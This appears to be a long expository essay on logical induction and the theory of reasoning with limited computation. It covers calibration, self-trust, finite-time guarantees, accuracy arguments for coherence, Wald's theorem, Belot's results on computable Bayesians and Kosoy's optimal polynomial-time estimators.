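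Regret is misleading here too. After 111 statements, the forecaster who always says 50% has a total Brier score of 27.75, while someone who always said "true" would have scored 10. After 1,111 statements, the forecaster has 277.75, while someone who always said "false" would have scored 101. In both cases the forecaster's average regret is about 0.16 per statement, and it returns to at least 0.15 at the end of every cluster. The regret bounds for exponential weights don't apply, because they require the forecaster to learn each answer before making the next forecast. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied the general problem of predicting computations when answers can arrive arbitrarily late. They found that even an optimal forecaster's average regret might not approach zero. They therefore judged forecasters on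 sparse subsequences, in which successive statements are far enough apart to be independent.

For the clusters, recurring calibration guarantees very little. If the market's prices are near 50 cents, the fraction of true statements must keep returning to about 50%. But a fraction that swings between 9% and 91% also passes through 30% on every swing, so a forecaster who always said 30% would pass the same test.

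This forecaster fails recurring unbiasedness on the first statement of each cluster if half of the relevant digits are even in the long run. Its bias on those statements then approaches −20 percentage points, and a trader can profit from it. The feedback theorem also applies to the clusters if a weighting selects one statement, skips ahead until a program can compute that statement's digit, and then selects another. The market's bias on the selected statements must approach zero, whether or not the digits look random.

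A stronger version of the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies proves that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 50 cents. It requires the frequency to be 50% only under "patient" weightings, which put no more than a fixed total weight on the days between n and some much later day f(n). A patient weighting can't put much weight on any one large cluster, so the clusters no longer make the frequency swing. The result holds for the whole sequence, although each patient weighting covers only a sparse selection of the statements.

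One could also judge the forecaster by its conditional probabilities. Given that one statement in a cluster is true, the others are certain. Garrabrant and colleagues considered and rejected this approach because people usually want the probability of the statement itself. Calculating the probability of the nth statement from the conditional ones requires combining 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases, one for each way the earlier statements could have turned out, and small errors in so many cases could make the answer useless.

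### How a forecaster can cheat at calibration

A forecaster can also look well calibrated while making poor forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can bring the rate up to 80% by assigning that probability to statements they know are true.

For example, suppose a forecaster has given 80% to 100 statements, of which only 70 are true. The forecaster then adds 50 statements that it has already proved, and gives them 80% as well. Now 120 of the 150 statements are true, which is exactly 80%, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. An honest forecaster would give 70% to the first 100 statements and 100% to the other 50, and would also be perfectly calibrated. But the first forecaster has a worse total Brier score, with 22 for the uncertain statements and 2 for the proved ones, or 24, compared with 21 for the honest forecaster.

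Recurring unbiasedness makes this cheat harder. If a program can efficiently separate the two kinds of statement, one weighting can select the uncertain statements, which are priced 10 cents too high, and another can select the proved ones, which are priced 20 cents too low. If the forecaster kept cheating in this way, a trader could profit from both errors by selling the uncertain statements and buying the proved ones, even though the errors cancel out in the calibration record.

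The protection covers only differences that an allowed weighting can detect. If no efficient rule can separate the two kinds of statement, no trader can exploit the difference, and 80% is a reasonable price for a statement drawn from the mixture. The market would not be leaving out available information, unlike the forecaster in the example, which could identify the statements it had proved but did not use that information in its probabilities.

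### Introspection and self-trust

Some theorems about a market's beliefs about its own prices don't fit neatly into either group. One is introspection, which means roughly that the market comes to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its current prices. If the price of φₙ on day n is clearly between 60 and 70 cents, the market assigns a probability near 1 to the statement "today's price of φₙ is between 60 and 70 cents". If the price is clearly outside that range, the probability is near 0. This could be called performance, because the probabilities are accurate about a fact, or equally coherence, because that fact is one of the market's own beliefs.

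Under self-trust, the market's price for φₙ on day n approaches its current expectation of φₙ's price on a chosen later day. Roughly, the market's current probability for a statement is at least 95%, conditional on its later probability for that statement being above 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues' exact theorem uses continuous thresholds, because self-referential statements would make a version with a sharp cutoff false.

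Trusting one's later beliefs doesn't make them accurate. By Dawid's argument, even a Bayesian who is sure that 91% of the digits of π are nines expects its later forecasts to be well calibrated. Self-trust is reassuring in a logical inductor mainly because other theorems limit the bias of the forecasts it trusts.

### Do many good consequences justify the criterion?

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, asks what characterizes good reasoning about mathematics if immunity to bad bets does not. It calls logical induction an early attempt in this area. Garrabrant and colleagues use a limited form of immunity to bad bets as their criterion, and they offer its consequences as evidence. Logical inductors have 12 of the 17 properties that Garrabrant and colleagues list, including ten that they hadn't designed the criterion to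 produce. They conclude that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. MIRI made a similarly modest claim when it announced the result.

The best support for this argument is that other people had asked for many of these properties long before. Good asked for approximate coherence, and Savage asked for probabilities that match frequencies. Before logical induction, MIRI had only separate methods for the two. The criterion mentions neither property but implies both, which would be a surprising coincidence if it had nothing to do with good reasoning.

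A critic can reply that the list itself came from intuition, as Garrabrant and colleagues say. Intuition is also a questionable guide here, because the list includes Gaifman inductivity, which no computable method can combine with coherence in the limit, and introspection, which they admit may not always be desirable.

An intuition can also be formalized in more than one way, and several of the theorems are weaker than the intuitions that motivated them. For example, logical inductors can violate non-dogmatism on particular days and satisfy it only in the limit. Similarly, people who want calibrated forecasts probably don't have in mind a record that can be off by 40 percentage points at the end of every cluster.

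The number of properties also overstates the evidence, because they are closely related. Recurring calibration is a special case of recurring unbiasedness, and provability induction is a special case of learning frequencies. More generally, the criterion implies any property whose violation would let an efficient trader exploit the market. The properties it fails to deliver are ones that traders can't enforce:

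- Two of them, efficiency and the ability to decide what to think about, concern the cost of computing the prices. Traders respond only to the prices themselves.
- Gaifman inductivity requires certainty about true general claims that the axioms can't prove, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, and buying shares in those doesn't exploit the market.

The remaining two properties are giving sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true, and using old evidence to support new theories. Garrabrant and colleagues consider both cases unclear. The total of 12 out of 17 therefore depends heavily on how many of the listed properties concern mistakes that someone can bet against. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) acknowledges that logical inductors have many desirable properties, but notes that the theory gives no upper limits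 on a reasoner's capabilities and no effective estimates of how much computation a task will take.

The objection about intuition matters less for the performance theorems, because bias worsens a forecaster's score by a measurable amount. If a forecaster's probabilities are too high by an average of 30 percentage points, subtracting 0.3 from each lowers the average Brier score by 0.3², or 0.09. People can want that improvement whatever they think rationality requires. Self-trust and non-dogmatism are not as directly linked to a score, so the case for them relies more on intuition.

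Other criteria also have attractive consequences. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) requires an agent to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and to follow the hypotheses whose predicted rewards hold up. It too defends its criterion mainly by showing that good behavior follows from it. For example, if one option always pays a random amount averaging μ, the agent learns to earn at least μ. This criterion concerns decisions instead of probabilities, so it doesn't conflict with the logical induction criterion. But if the same kind of argument can support both, it can't show that either one is the definition of good reasoning.

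## What do the guarantees say about any particular day?

The theorems in the previous section describe what happens as the day number grows without limit. But anyone using a logical inductor reads its prices on a particular day and will want to know how far off they could be. The criterion alone can't answer that, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor.

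"Logical Induction" gives the example of a logical inductor after someone sets all its prices to zero on day 23. On that day it assigns probability 0 to both "1 + 1 = 2" and "1 + 1 ≠ 2", but it still meets the logical induction criterion. It would still meet the criterion if someone did the same on each of the first billion days.

The proof takes a trader that exploits one of the markets and builds a trader that exploits the other by making the same trades. These trades cost the same in both markets on every day when the prices agree. The traders' net worths can therefore differ only because of the finitely many changed days, which contribute at most a fixed amount, and that can't turn unlimited gains into limited ones. The only complication is that a trader's formulas can refer to old prices, for example by using a sentence's price on day 23 to decide how many shares to buy every day from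 then on. If that price differs between the markets, the same formulas would produce different trades, so the new trader's formulas have the first market's prices from the changed days written in as constants.

Any finite list of prices could therefore be the start of a logical inductor's record, so a finite record alone can't show that a program fails the criterion. Likewise, no finite record could contradict Dawid's forecaster, who was certain only of being calibrated in the long run.

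This tolerance is convenient in proofs. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a logical inductor conditions its prices on a new axiom consistent with the old ones, the result is a logical inductor for the larger set of axioms. Conditioning requires dividing by the new axiom's price, which is a problem if that price is zero or very close to it. This can happen on only finitely many days, so the proof changes the prices on those days.

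### No program can calculate how long to wait

The price of every theorem eventually stays close to $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate a day by which this will have happened. Such a program would calculate a day f(φ, ε) such that, if φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every later day. Anyone who had it could determine whether any given sentence is a theorem.

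They would do this by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

- If φ is a theorem, the first search finds a proof. The second never finds anything, because f guarantees a higher price on all those days.
- If φ is not a theorem, the first search never finds anything. But a logical inductor's final price for φ is then below $1, because it is non-dogmatic in the limit. So for some b, the price is below 1 − 1/b on all late enough days, and the second search succeeds.

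Exactly one search succeeds, and which one succeeds shows whether φ is a theorem. No program can determine this for every sentence of a theory like Peano arithmetic, so f isn't computable.

For example, suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Let φ be the claim that this program halts. If the program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does. So if f(φ, 0.1) were a million, a price of 90 cents or less on day 1,000,001 would show that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

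The argument uses only the facts that prices approach $1 for theorems and don't for other sentences, so it also applies to the program that gives every sentence a probability of 0 until it finds a proof. The obstacle is the halting problem, which a different criterion for good beliefs would not remove. However, the proof covers all sentences at once, so it leaves open whether someone could calculate a waiting time for a narrower class, such as claims about specific digits of π, which a program can always settle eventually.

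### What the algorithm guarantees

The criterion allows any finite loss, but the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues use to meet it loses only a limited amount to each trader. The limit follows from how the algorithm's merged trader works. It gives a weight of 1/2^(k+b) to the copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars. It can lose at most $2 on all its copies together, and its total gain is always less than $1.

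Let G be the copy's net worth in some plausible world. The copy contributes G/2^(k+b) to the merged trader, and the others subtract at most 2, so

G/2^(k+b) − 2 < 1, which gives G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

If the original trader's possible losses never reach b dollars, the copy makes the same trades, so the limit applies to the original too. The limit holds on every day and in every plausible world, but it covers only trades from day k onward, because the algorithm ignores trader number k before then.

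| Position on the list | Budget | Limit on gains | Shares the trader could buy 50 cents too cheaply before reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $12 | 24 |
| 1 | $5 | $192 | 384 |
| 20 | $5 | $100,663,296 | 201,326,592 |
| 100 | $5 | about $1.2 × 10³² | about 2.4 × 10³² |

Suppose the trader at position 20 buys one 50-cent share of the same theorem each day and needs a $5 budget, like the buyer of "1 + 1 = 2" in the earlier example. Under the limit of about $100 million, the market could keep charging 50 cents for 201 million days. If the algorithm computed one day's prices every second, it would take more than six years to get through those days, and its brute-force search for prices is far slower than that.

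A trader that reinvests its profits gives a much better result. Suppose the trader at position 20 starts with $1 and can generate theorems that the market sells for 50 cents or less. It buys one share for every dollar it has, waits for the proof, and then bets again. Each bet increases its money by at least half, so after 39 bets it would have more than $7 million. This trader's limit is about $6.3 million, so the algorithm can lose at most 38 of these bets. But the trader has to wait for each proof, so the bets can be spread over any number of days.

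Position 20 is also unrealistically early. The list has to include every program, and if it goes in order of length, a 20-bit program comes after about a million shorter ones. The limit on its gains then has more than 300,000 digits, and the reinvesting trader might need 1.8 million bets to correct the mistake. A useful program is likely to be much longer than 20 bits. Someone who knows beforehand which strategy matters can put it first, but then they already know what the market is supposed to learn.

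The limit constrains single days, but only slightly. Suppose the trader at position 20 is ready to spend up to a dollar on some sentence if its price falls almost to zero. At a price of one twelve-millionth of a dollar, it could buy enough shares to exceed its limit in any plausible world where the sentence is true. The algorithm therefore has to keep the price above that until the deductive process rules the sentence out. There is no such minimum for sentences that nobody trades. The traders the algorithm considers on any given day mention only finitely many sentences, and it gives every other sentence and its negation a price of exactly 0.

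### How much computation is a day?

These limits are stated in dollars and days, but a user has to supply computing time. Andrew Critch, one of the inventors of logical induction, and David Krueger raise this problem in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They want a way to calculate the least and the most that a reasoner could achieve with given computing resources. Such figures could, for example, help people decide how much computation they can safely allow a group of AI systems. Logical induction doesn't yet provide these figures, and Critch and Krueger suggest improving it so that it does.

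The bound on traders' gains doesn't fill that gap. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm has no definite running time, because the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions it tries as prices. They expect some tradeoff between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how quickly those prices converge, but leave measuring it as an open problem. Work on heuristic estimators has come closer to what Critch and Krueger want, since it compares error directly with computing time.

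The length of a day is also arbitrary. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a post by one of the inventors, states that keeping only an ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) produces one that withstands exponential-time traders. The first five of these days are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4,294,967,296. If we relabel them as days 1 to 5, and continue in the same way, the market meets a much stronger criterion with the same prices. So a guarantee that a market will learn a pattern "by day n" means little unless we know how much computing happens in a day.

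### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm has an "abysmal runtime" and isn't meant for practical use. They argue that the right comparison is with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, not with efficient methods such as belief propagation, which approximates probabilities in networks of related variables. Solomonoff's predictor combines the predictions of every program that might be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights by Bayesian conditioning. No computer can run it, but statisticians and machine learning researchers commonly use the same basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalizing complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will be similarly useful for reasoning about mathematics.

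They also suggest a test in which researchers would choose a narrow subject, collect some very fast traders, and use a standard optimization method such as gradient descent to find prices at which these traders trade very little. The comparison with Solomonoff doesn't show whether the resulting program would learn logical patterns well, which is an empirical question.

The comparison is a fair reply to complaints about running time, since a logical inductor is computable and Solomonoff's predictor is not. It is a weaker reply to complaints about finite-time guarantees, because Solomonoff's predictor has a fairly good one. If it halves a program's weight for each additional bit, the regret argument for Bayesian mixtures shows that its total log loss exceeds that of any K-bit program by at most K × ln 2. For a 1,000-bit program, this is about 693, however many predictions it makes. A version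 of the logical induction algorithm could also weight traders by length, since the proof requires only that their possible losses have a finite total. But a trader may have to wait a very long time for a proof before it can bet again, whereas Solomonoff's predictor receives each outcome before making the next prediction.

Both guarantees limit totals, so neither is much help on a particular day.

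### The final beliefs fail the criterion

A logical inductor's daily prices approach final prices that are fully coherent and correct about every statement that the axioms settle. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, as predictions of sequences of bits, these final prices are at least as good as Solomonoff's up to a constant factor. But *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, shows that a market that used the final prices every day would fail the logical induction criterion.

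The proof uses a branching tree of sentences, with two at the first level, four at the second and 2ᵐ at level m. Each sentence at level m can be read as describing a different possibility for the first m bits of an unknown sequence. Exactly one sentence at each level is true, but the axioms don't determine which. If the prices are coherent, those at each level add up to $1, so at least one sentence at level m costs no more than 1/2ᵐ dollars.

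A trader goes through the tree one sentence at a time. Each day it sells whatever it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next sentence. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than $1. By the time it has gone through level 20, it has owned at least 1,048,576 shares of some sentence, each worth $1 in some world that was plausible on the day it held them. Deeper levels contain even cheaper sentences, so its highest plausible net worth has no limit, and it exploits the market. If the fixed prices were incoherent, a simpler trader could exploit them.

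An actual logical inductor avoids this because its prices keep moving. The trader can't count on selling a cheap sentence tomorrow for what it paid today. If the trader keeps losing money on these sales, its losses have no limit either.

Diffractor took the result as a sign that the criterion is too strong, because it constrains how prices approach their limit as well as what the limit is. The post proposes two ways to weaken it:

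- Gains would count only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. In the proof, a trader can make unlimited gains within a single world, by following the cheaper branch at every level. But no program can list that world's branches. If one could, the final prices along them would stay above some positive amount.
- The trader's net worth would have to grow steadily toward infinity in some world. In the proof it is usually −$1 and only occasionally jumps to a large value.

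A commenter doubted that the second change would help and sketched a trader that could defeat it. The trader buys shares in a chain of increasingly specific statements, such as "A", "A and B", "A and B and C", chosen so that the nth share costs at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. It can buy at least one share of each for a total of $1 and keep them all. If all the statements are true, its wealth grows without limit. The commenter also corrected the post's original example, which built the tree from statements about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. Some of these statements imply others, so not every branch is possible. Self-referential sentences avoid this problem.

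The result is awkward for anyone who wants the criterion to identify accurate beliefs. A market can satisfy the criterion even if it gives every theorem a probability of 0 for its first billion days, while a market that is right about every theorem from the first day can fail it. But the trader in Diffractor's proof profits only on undecidable sentences, and it never collects the money. On statements that the axioms settle, the rejected market has a Brier score of 0, the best possible score. Someone who judges forecasts by their accuracy on such statements could object to the final prices only because no program can compute them.

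### Does coherence promise more on a given day?

Coherence in the limit doesn't constrain the prices on day 23 any more than the logical induction criterion does, because changing one day's prices doesn't change their limit. The same is true of inductive coherence.

It is also impossible to calculate how long to wait for coherence. If a program could find, for every sentence and margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its final value, it could calculate coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic to any precision, which Mercier and colleagues proved impossible.

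Propositional coherence does constrain every day's prices, and the distribution in *An Untrollable Mathematician* has this property from the start. Checking a finite list of forecasts for this kind of coherence, unlike checking their accuracy, doesn't require knowing which statements are true. The obvious way to check is with a truth table, but the table grows quickly, and with 30 simple statements it has more than a billion rows.

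The table shows which guarantees a market could still satisfy if it set every price to zero on day 23.

| Guarantee | Could this market satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Logical induction criterion | Yes |
| Coherence in the limit | Yes |
| Inductive coherence | Yes |
| Propositional coherence every day | No |
| The algorithm's limit on each trader's gains | Only if no trader bought too many shares that day |

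Propositional coherence is the only one of these that always excludes the ruined prices, but it still allows the 91% forecasts for nines. The limit on traders' gains would eventually force the algorithm to abandon those forecasts, if the digits of π keep behaving as they have so far. But the user can't determine from that limit whether today is before that happens.

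## Does accuracy require coherence when computation is limited?

The Dutch book argument shows only that incoherent beliefs can lose money in bets. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce gave another reason to want coherent forecasts, based on truth instead of betting. He argued that incoherent beliefs are less accurate than they could have been, whatever the facts turn out to be.

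### A coherent forecast beats every incoherent one

Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.6 to a statement A and 0.6 to "not A". Exactly one of them is true, so the total Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, whichever it is. Giving 0.5 to each would have scored 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The forecaster could therefore have guaranteed a better (lower) score without learning anything about A.

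A graph shows why if each forecast is plotted as a point, with the probability of A on the horizontal axis and the probability of "not A" on the vertical axis. The two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. A forecast's total Brier score is its squared distance from the actual world. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest coherent forecast is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) is a step at right angles to the line, so by Pythagoras's theorem it lowers the Brier score by 0.02 whichever world is actual.

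*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the general result for any finite list of events. Each possible world is a point whose coordinates are 0s and 1s, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of those points. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one lowers its total penalty in every possible world. A coherent forecast can't be improved in this way, because its probabilities come from some weighting of the possible worlds, and under that weighting it has a lower expected penalty than any rival. Any rival must therefore do worse in at least one world.

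The theorem covers every continuous scoring rule that is proper. A rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by announcing what they believe. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone who believes a claim is 60% likely, and who therefore expects a Brier score of 0.24 from announcing 60% and 0.2425 from announcing 65%. If the penalty were the size of the error instead of its square, the expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.47, so this person would do better by exaggerating.

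The argument for coherence fails under that improper rule. Giving 0.6 to both A and "not A" gets a total penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 in either world, and so does giving 0.5 to both. No forecast does better in both worlds, because any forecast's penalties in the two worlds add up to 2. The accuracy argument therefore depends on accepting proper scoring rules. It depends less on continuity, since Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced that condition with the weakest one that works.

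### When A is a theorem

Now suppose that A is a theorem, but the forecaster hasn't found a proof. The point (0, 1) no longer represents a possible world, so the only coherent forecast is 1 for A and 0 for "not A". This forecast has a penalty of 0, so it is certain to beat a forecast of 0.5 for each claim, as well as one of 0.6 for each. Under the accuracy argument, as under the strict Dutch book argument, the forecaster should therefore assign 1 to A even without a proof.

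A forecaster can follow the advice for ordinary events. To replace 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.5 and 0.5, the forecaster only needs to know that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. But to find the nearest fully coherent forecast for a mathematical statement, the forecaster has to work out which worlds are possible, which they couldn't do in the first place.

Some philosophers accept this consequence. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* presents the accuracy argument as one of the arguments that rationality requires logical omniscience. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) instead builds on Hacking's work to develop a form of Bayesianism that permits logical ignorance. If we count a world as possible until the reasoner has ruled it out, then assigning 0.5 to both an unproved theorem and its negation is acceptable, while assigning 0.6 to both is still a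 mistake. Correcting that mistake improves the reasoner's actual score, because a reasoner whose proofs contain no errors will not have ruled out the actual world.

However, the improvement may be small. Changing probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.6 for not-A to 0.5 each reduces inaccuracy by 0.02, while working out whether A is true would reduce it by 0.52. A reasoner with little time might do better to work on A and leave the inconsistency alone. The theorem doesn't cover this choice because it assumes that achieving coherence takes no computation.

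### Coherent forecasts can be very inaccurate

The theorem says that some coherent forecast beats each incoherent one, but not that every coherent forecast does. The table compares four forecasts.

| Probabilities for A and "not A" | Do they add up to 1? | Total Brier score if A is true | Total Brier score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | No | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
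| 0.4 and 0.6 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Yes | 0.02 | 1.62 |

If A is false, the confident forecaster in the last row receives three times the penalty of the incoherent one. The third row shows that correcting incoherence carelessly can also do harm. Someone who assigns 0.6 to both A and "not A" could make the probabilities sum to 1 by lowering the probability of A to 0.4. If A is true, that raises the penalty from 0.52 to 0.72.

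### Wald's theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a similar theorem about whole methods for turning data into decisions. A commenter on the debate between Filan and Garriga-Alonso used it to defend Bayesian methods, reasoning that if a frequentist procedure is good, some prior must correspond to it.

A method's risk is its average loss for a given true value of the unknown quantity. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under weak conditions, for any method there is a Bayesian method whose risk is no higher for every possible value.

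For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. A forecaster sees one toss and gives a probability that the coin is the 80% one. A cautious forecaster who says 60% after heads and 40% after tails has an expected Brier score of 0.20 with either coin. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for the two coins says 80% after heads and 20% after tails, and has an expected score of 0.16 with either coin.

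The proof is easiest to see with two possible values. Each method has two risks, one for each value, which we can plot as a point. A forecaster can also choose between two methods at random, which gives every point on the line segment between their points, so the set of achievable points is convex. If no method beats a given one, its point is on the lower left edge of the set, and some straight line touches the set there without cutting through it. The slope of this line gives a pair of weights, which serve as the prior, and no other method has a lower average risk under those weights.

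Even with unlimited computation, this is a weaker defense of Bayesian methods than it may seem. A Bayesian who starts out 99.9% sure that the coin is the 80% one also uses a method that nothing beats, but has an expected Brier score of about 0.99 if it is the other coin. The theorem gives no reason to prefer a sensible prior to this one. In mathematics, the unknown has only one possible value, so the only unbeaten method is the one that gives the right answer.

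Wald's theorem also compares methods without accounting for how long they take. The Bayesian method that beats a fast one may be too slow to use, or impossible for any program to carry out. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) identifies a related difficulty for statisticians, who often have to consider infinite-dimensional spaces of possible scenarios using computers that can only do finite calculations.

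Part of the proof still works if we compare fast methods only with other fast methods. Choosing at random between two fast methods is also fast, so the set of achievable risks is still convex. So when there are finitely many possible values, a fast method that no other fast method beats minimizes some weighted average of risks among fast methods. The weights still look like a prior, but the method need not condition on data, and its forecasts for different statements need not be coherent.

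### A problem that no Bayesian program can solve

Daniel Osherson, who helped prove the dominance theorem, had earlier helped prove a result that counts against requiring coherence when computation is limited. *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism* (Osherson, Stob and Weinstein 1988) describes a learning problem that a Bayesian with unlimited computing power can solve. A non-Bayesian program can solve it too. Some program behaves like a Bayesian on the problem without solving it, but no program can both behave like a Bayesian on the problem and solve it.

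This doesn't contradict Wald, because a Bayesian method that no computer can run does as well as the successful program.

Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* (2025) studies the simpler task of predicting the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s. Given a numbered list of all computer programs, a sequence is self-describing if the number of 0s before its first 1 is the number of a program that generates the whole sequence. For example, a self-describing sequence that begins 0001 must be the output of program 3. A simple predictor can guess 0 until the first 1 appears, count the 0s, and then run the program with that number to predict the remaining bits. On any self-describing sequence, it makes only one mistake, at the first 1.

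A Bayesian with a computable prior does far worse on some of these sequences. The following proof adapts Belot's argument:

- Choose a threshold between 0.50 and 0.51 that the Bayesian's probability for "the next bit is 0" never exactly equals. Belot proves that there is always a computable one.
- Write a program that outputs as many 0s as its own number, followed by a 1. A standard result, the recursion theorem, lets a program refer to its own number.
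- From then on, the program calculates the Bayesian's probability for a 0 before each bit. It outputs 1 if the probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below.

The output is self-describing, but after the first 1 the Bayesian never gives the correct next bit a probability above 0.51. Its Brier score is therefore at least 0.49², or about 0.24, on each of those bits. This is hardly better than always answering 50%, while the simple predictor makes no further mistakes.

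The program that generates this sequence works like Dawid's adversary. It can always produce the next bit because a Bayesian has a probability for that bit after every possible history. The simple predictor, however, never gives a prediction if the number of 0s picks out a program that runs forever without printing anything. A program written to contradict this predictor would have to run itself to find out the prediction, so it would never finish generating a sequence.

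Belot also describes a gap that doesn't rely on the coding trick behind self-describing sequences. A program that sometimes gives no answer can have a share of failed predictions that approaches zero on every computable sequence, and no program that always gives an answer can match it.

Belot proves that Bayesian programs can imitate the successful ones, in that for every program that predicts bits, some computable prior favors the same bits. The Bayesian starts at 50% and runs the program. When the program answers, the Bayesian moves its probability slightly toward the predicted bit, and the longer the program took, the smaller the move. If the program takes six steps, the Bayesian gives the predicted bit a probability of 50.00001%. It agrees with the program about which bit is more likely, but its Brier score stays close to 0.25. The imitation also requires a strange prior, because a computable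 prior that learns all the self-describing sequences, even in this weak sense, can't give probability 1 to the claim that the sequence is computable, though the reasoner may know that it is.

Martin and Osherson (1995), in *A note on the use of probabilities by mechanical learners*, found a similar difficulty in a task where a learner has to decide whether an infinite sequence of coin tosses belongs to a given set. A learner with unlimited computing power can succeed by calculating, after each toss, the probability that the sequence belongs to the set, but they show that a program should not always use this strategy.

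These results concern strict Bayesians, whose probabilities all come from a single prior. They leave open whether an accurate program must be approximately coherent.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet about a license plate. A friend claims that the number on the plate, 7614829, is composite and offers you odds of 10 to 1 against its being prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about 6% of numbers that size are prime. You also see that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability that it's prime by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 22%. The bet is worth taking at those odds, although you would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

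Kosoy's theory asks for the most accurate estimates that a fast algorithm can make. For each size k, it draws a question x at random from some distribution, such as the numbers with k digits. The true answer f(x) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An algorithm P that runs in time polynomial in k is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

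where E is the average over the questions of size k and ε(k) shrinks toward zero as k grows. In other words, no fast rival has a noticeably better average Brier score. This is purely a performance standard and doesn't mention coherence. It also doesn't require a prior over the answers, although it does require a distribution over the questions.

Approximate coherence follows from optimality anyway. Let S be any function that a fast algorithm can compute, with values between −1 and 1, and let c be the average of (P − f) × S. If c isn't zero, P's errors are partly predictable, and a rival algorithm can reduce them by outputting P − cS. The rival's average squared error is lower than P's by at least c². But P is optimal to within ε(k), so c² can be at most ε(k). If ε(k) is 0.0001, c is between −0.01 and 0.01. The right correction can be different for each k, so the exact theorem lets rivals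 use a short "advice string" of extra information for each k.

Calibration follows if S is 1 when P gives a probability in a certain range and 0 otherwise. The average error in that range must then be close to zero, provided enough of the questions fall in it.

Proving the addition rule takes one more step. Suppose P₁ and P₂ are optimal estimators of whether x belongs to two sets that don't overlap. Their errors are nearly unrelated to every S, so the error of their sum is too. P₁ + P₂ is therefore an optimal estimator for the combined set. Kosoy also proves that any two optimal estimators for the same problem are close to each other on average, by letting S be the difference between them. So any optimal estimator built separately for the combined set must nearly equal P₁ + P₂ on most questions. This holds even if nobody has proved that the sets don't overlap, whereas the coherence theorems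 for logical inductors require a proof to exist.

Conditional probabilities also follow the usual ratio rule. To estimate the probability that x is in set A given that it is in set B, one can divide the estimated probability that x is in both by the estimated probability that it is in B, as long as B isn't too rare. If it is hard to tell that x is outside B, the conditional estimate is well defined even when x is outside B. This gives meaning to some questions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

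For fast estimators, then, near-optimal accuracy requires approximate coherence, at least on average over the questions, although coherence still doesn't require accuracy.

Kosoy also shows that the estimates can stay far from 0 and 1. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as cryptographers believe, then there are yes-or-no questions about a function's hidden input that no fast algorithm can answer noticeably better than a coin toss. Always answering 50% is then an optimal estimator, even though each question has a definite answer.

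The digits of π show a limitation of the definition of an optimal estimator. Suppose the only question of size k is "is the 10ᵏth digit a 7?" One fast algorithm always answers 1, which is exactly right when the digit is a 7, and another always answers 0, which is exactly right otherwise. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both at every large k, so its answer must nearly always be close to correct. A constant answer of 10% fails this test, and if no fast algorithm can work out the digits, no optimal estimator exists. Kosoy uses problems of this kind to prove that some problems have no optimal estimator. If the question for each k instead concerns a random place among the first 10ᵏ digits, 10% is optimal as long as no fast algorithm predicts the digits better.

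Logical inductors do give about 10% to the single sequence of digits, if it is pseudorandom, because their guarantees concern averages over many days.

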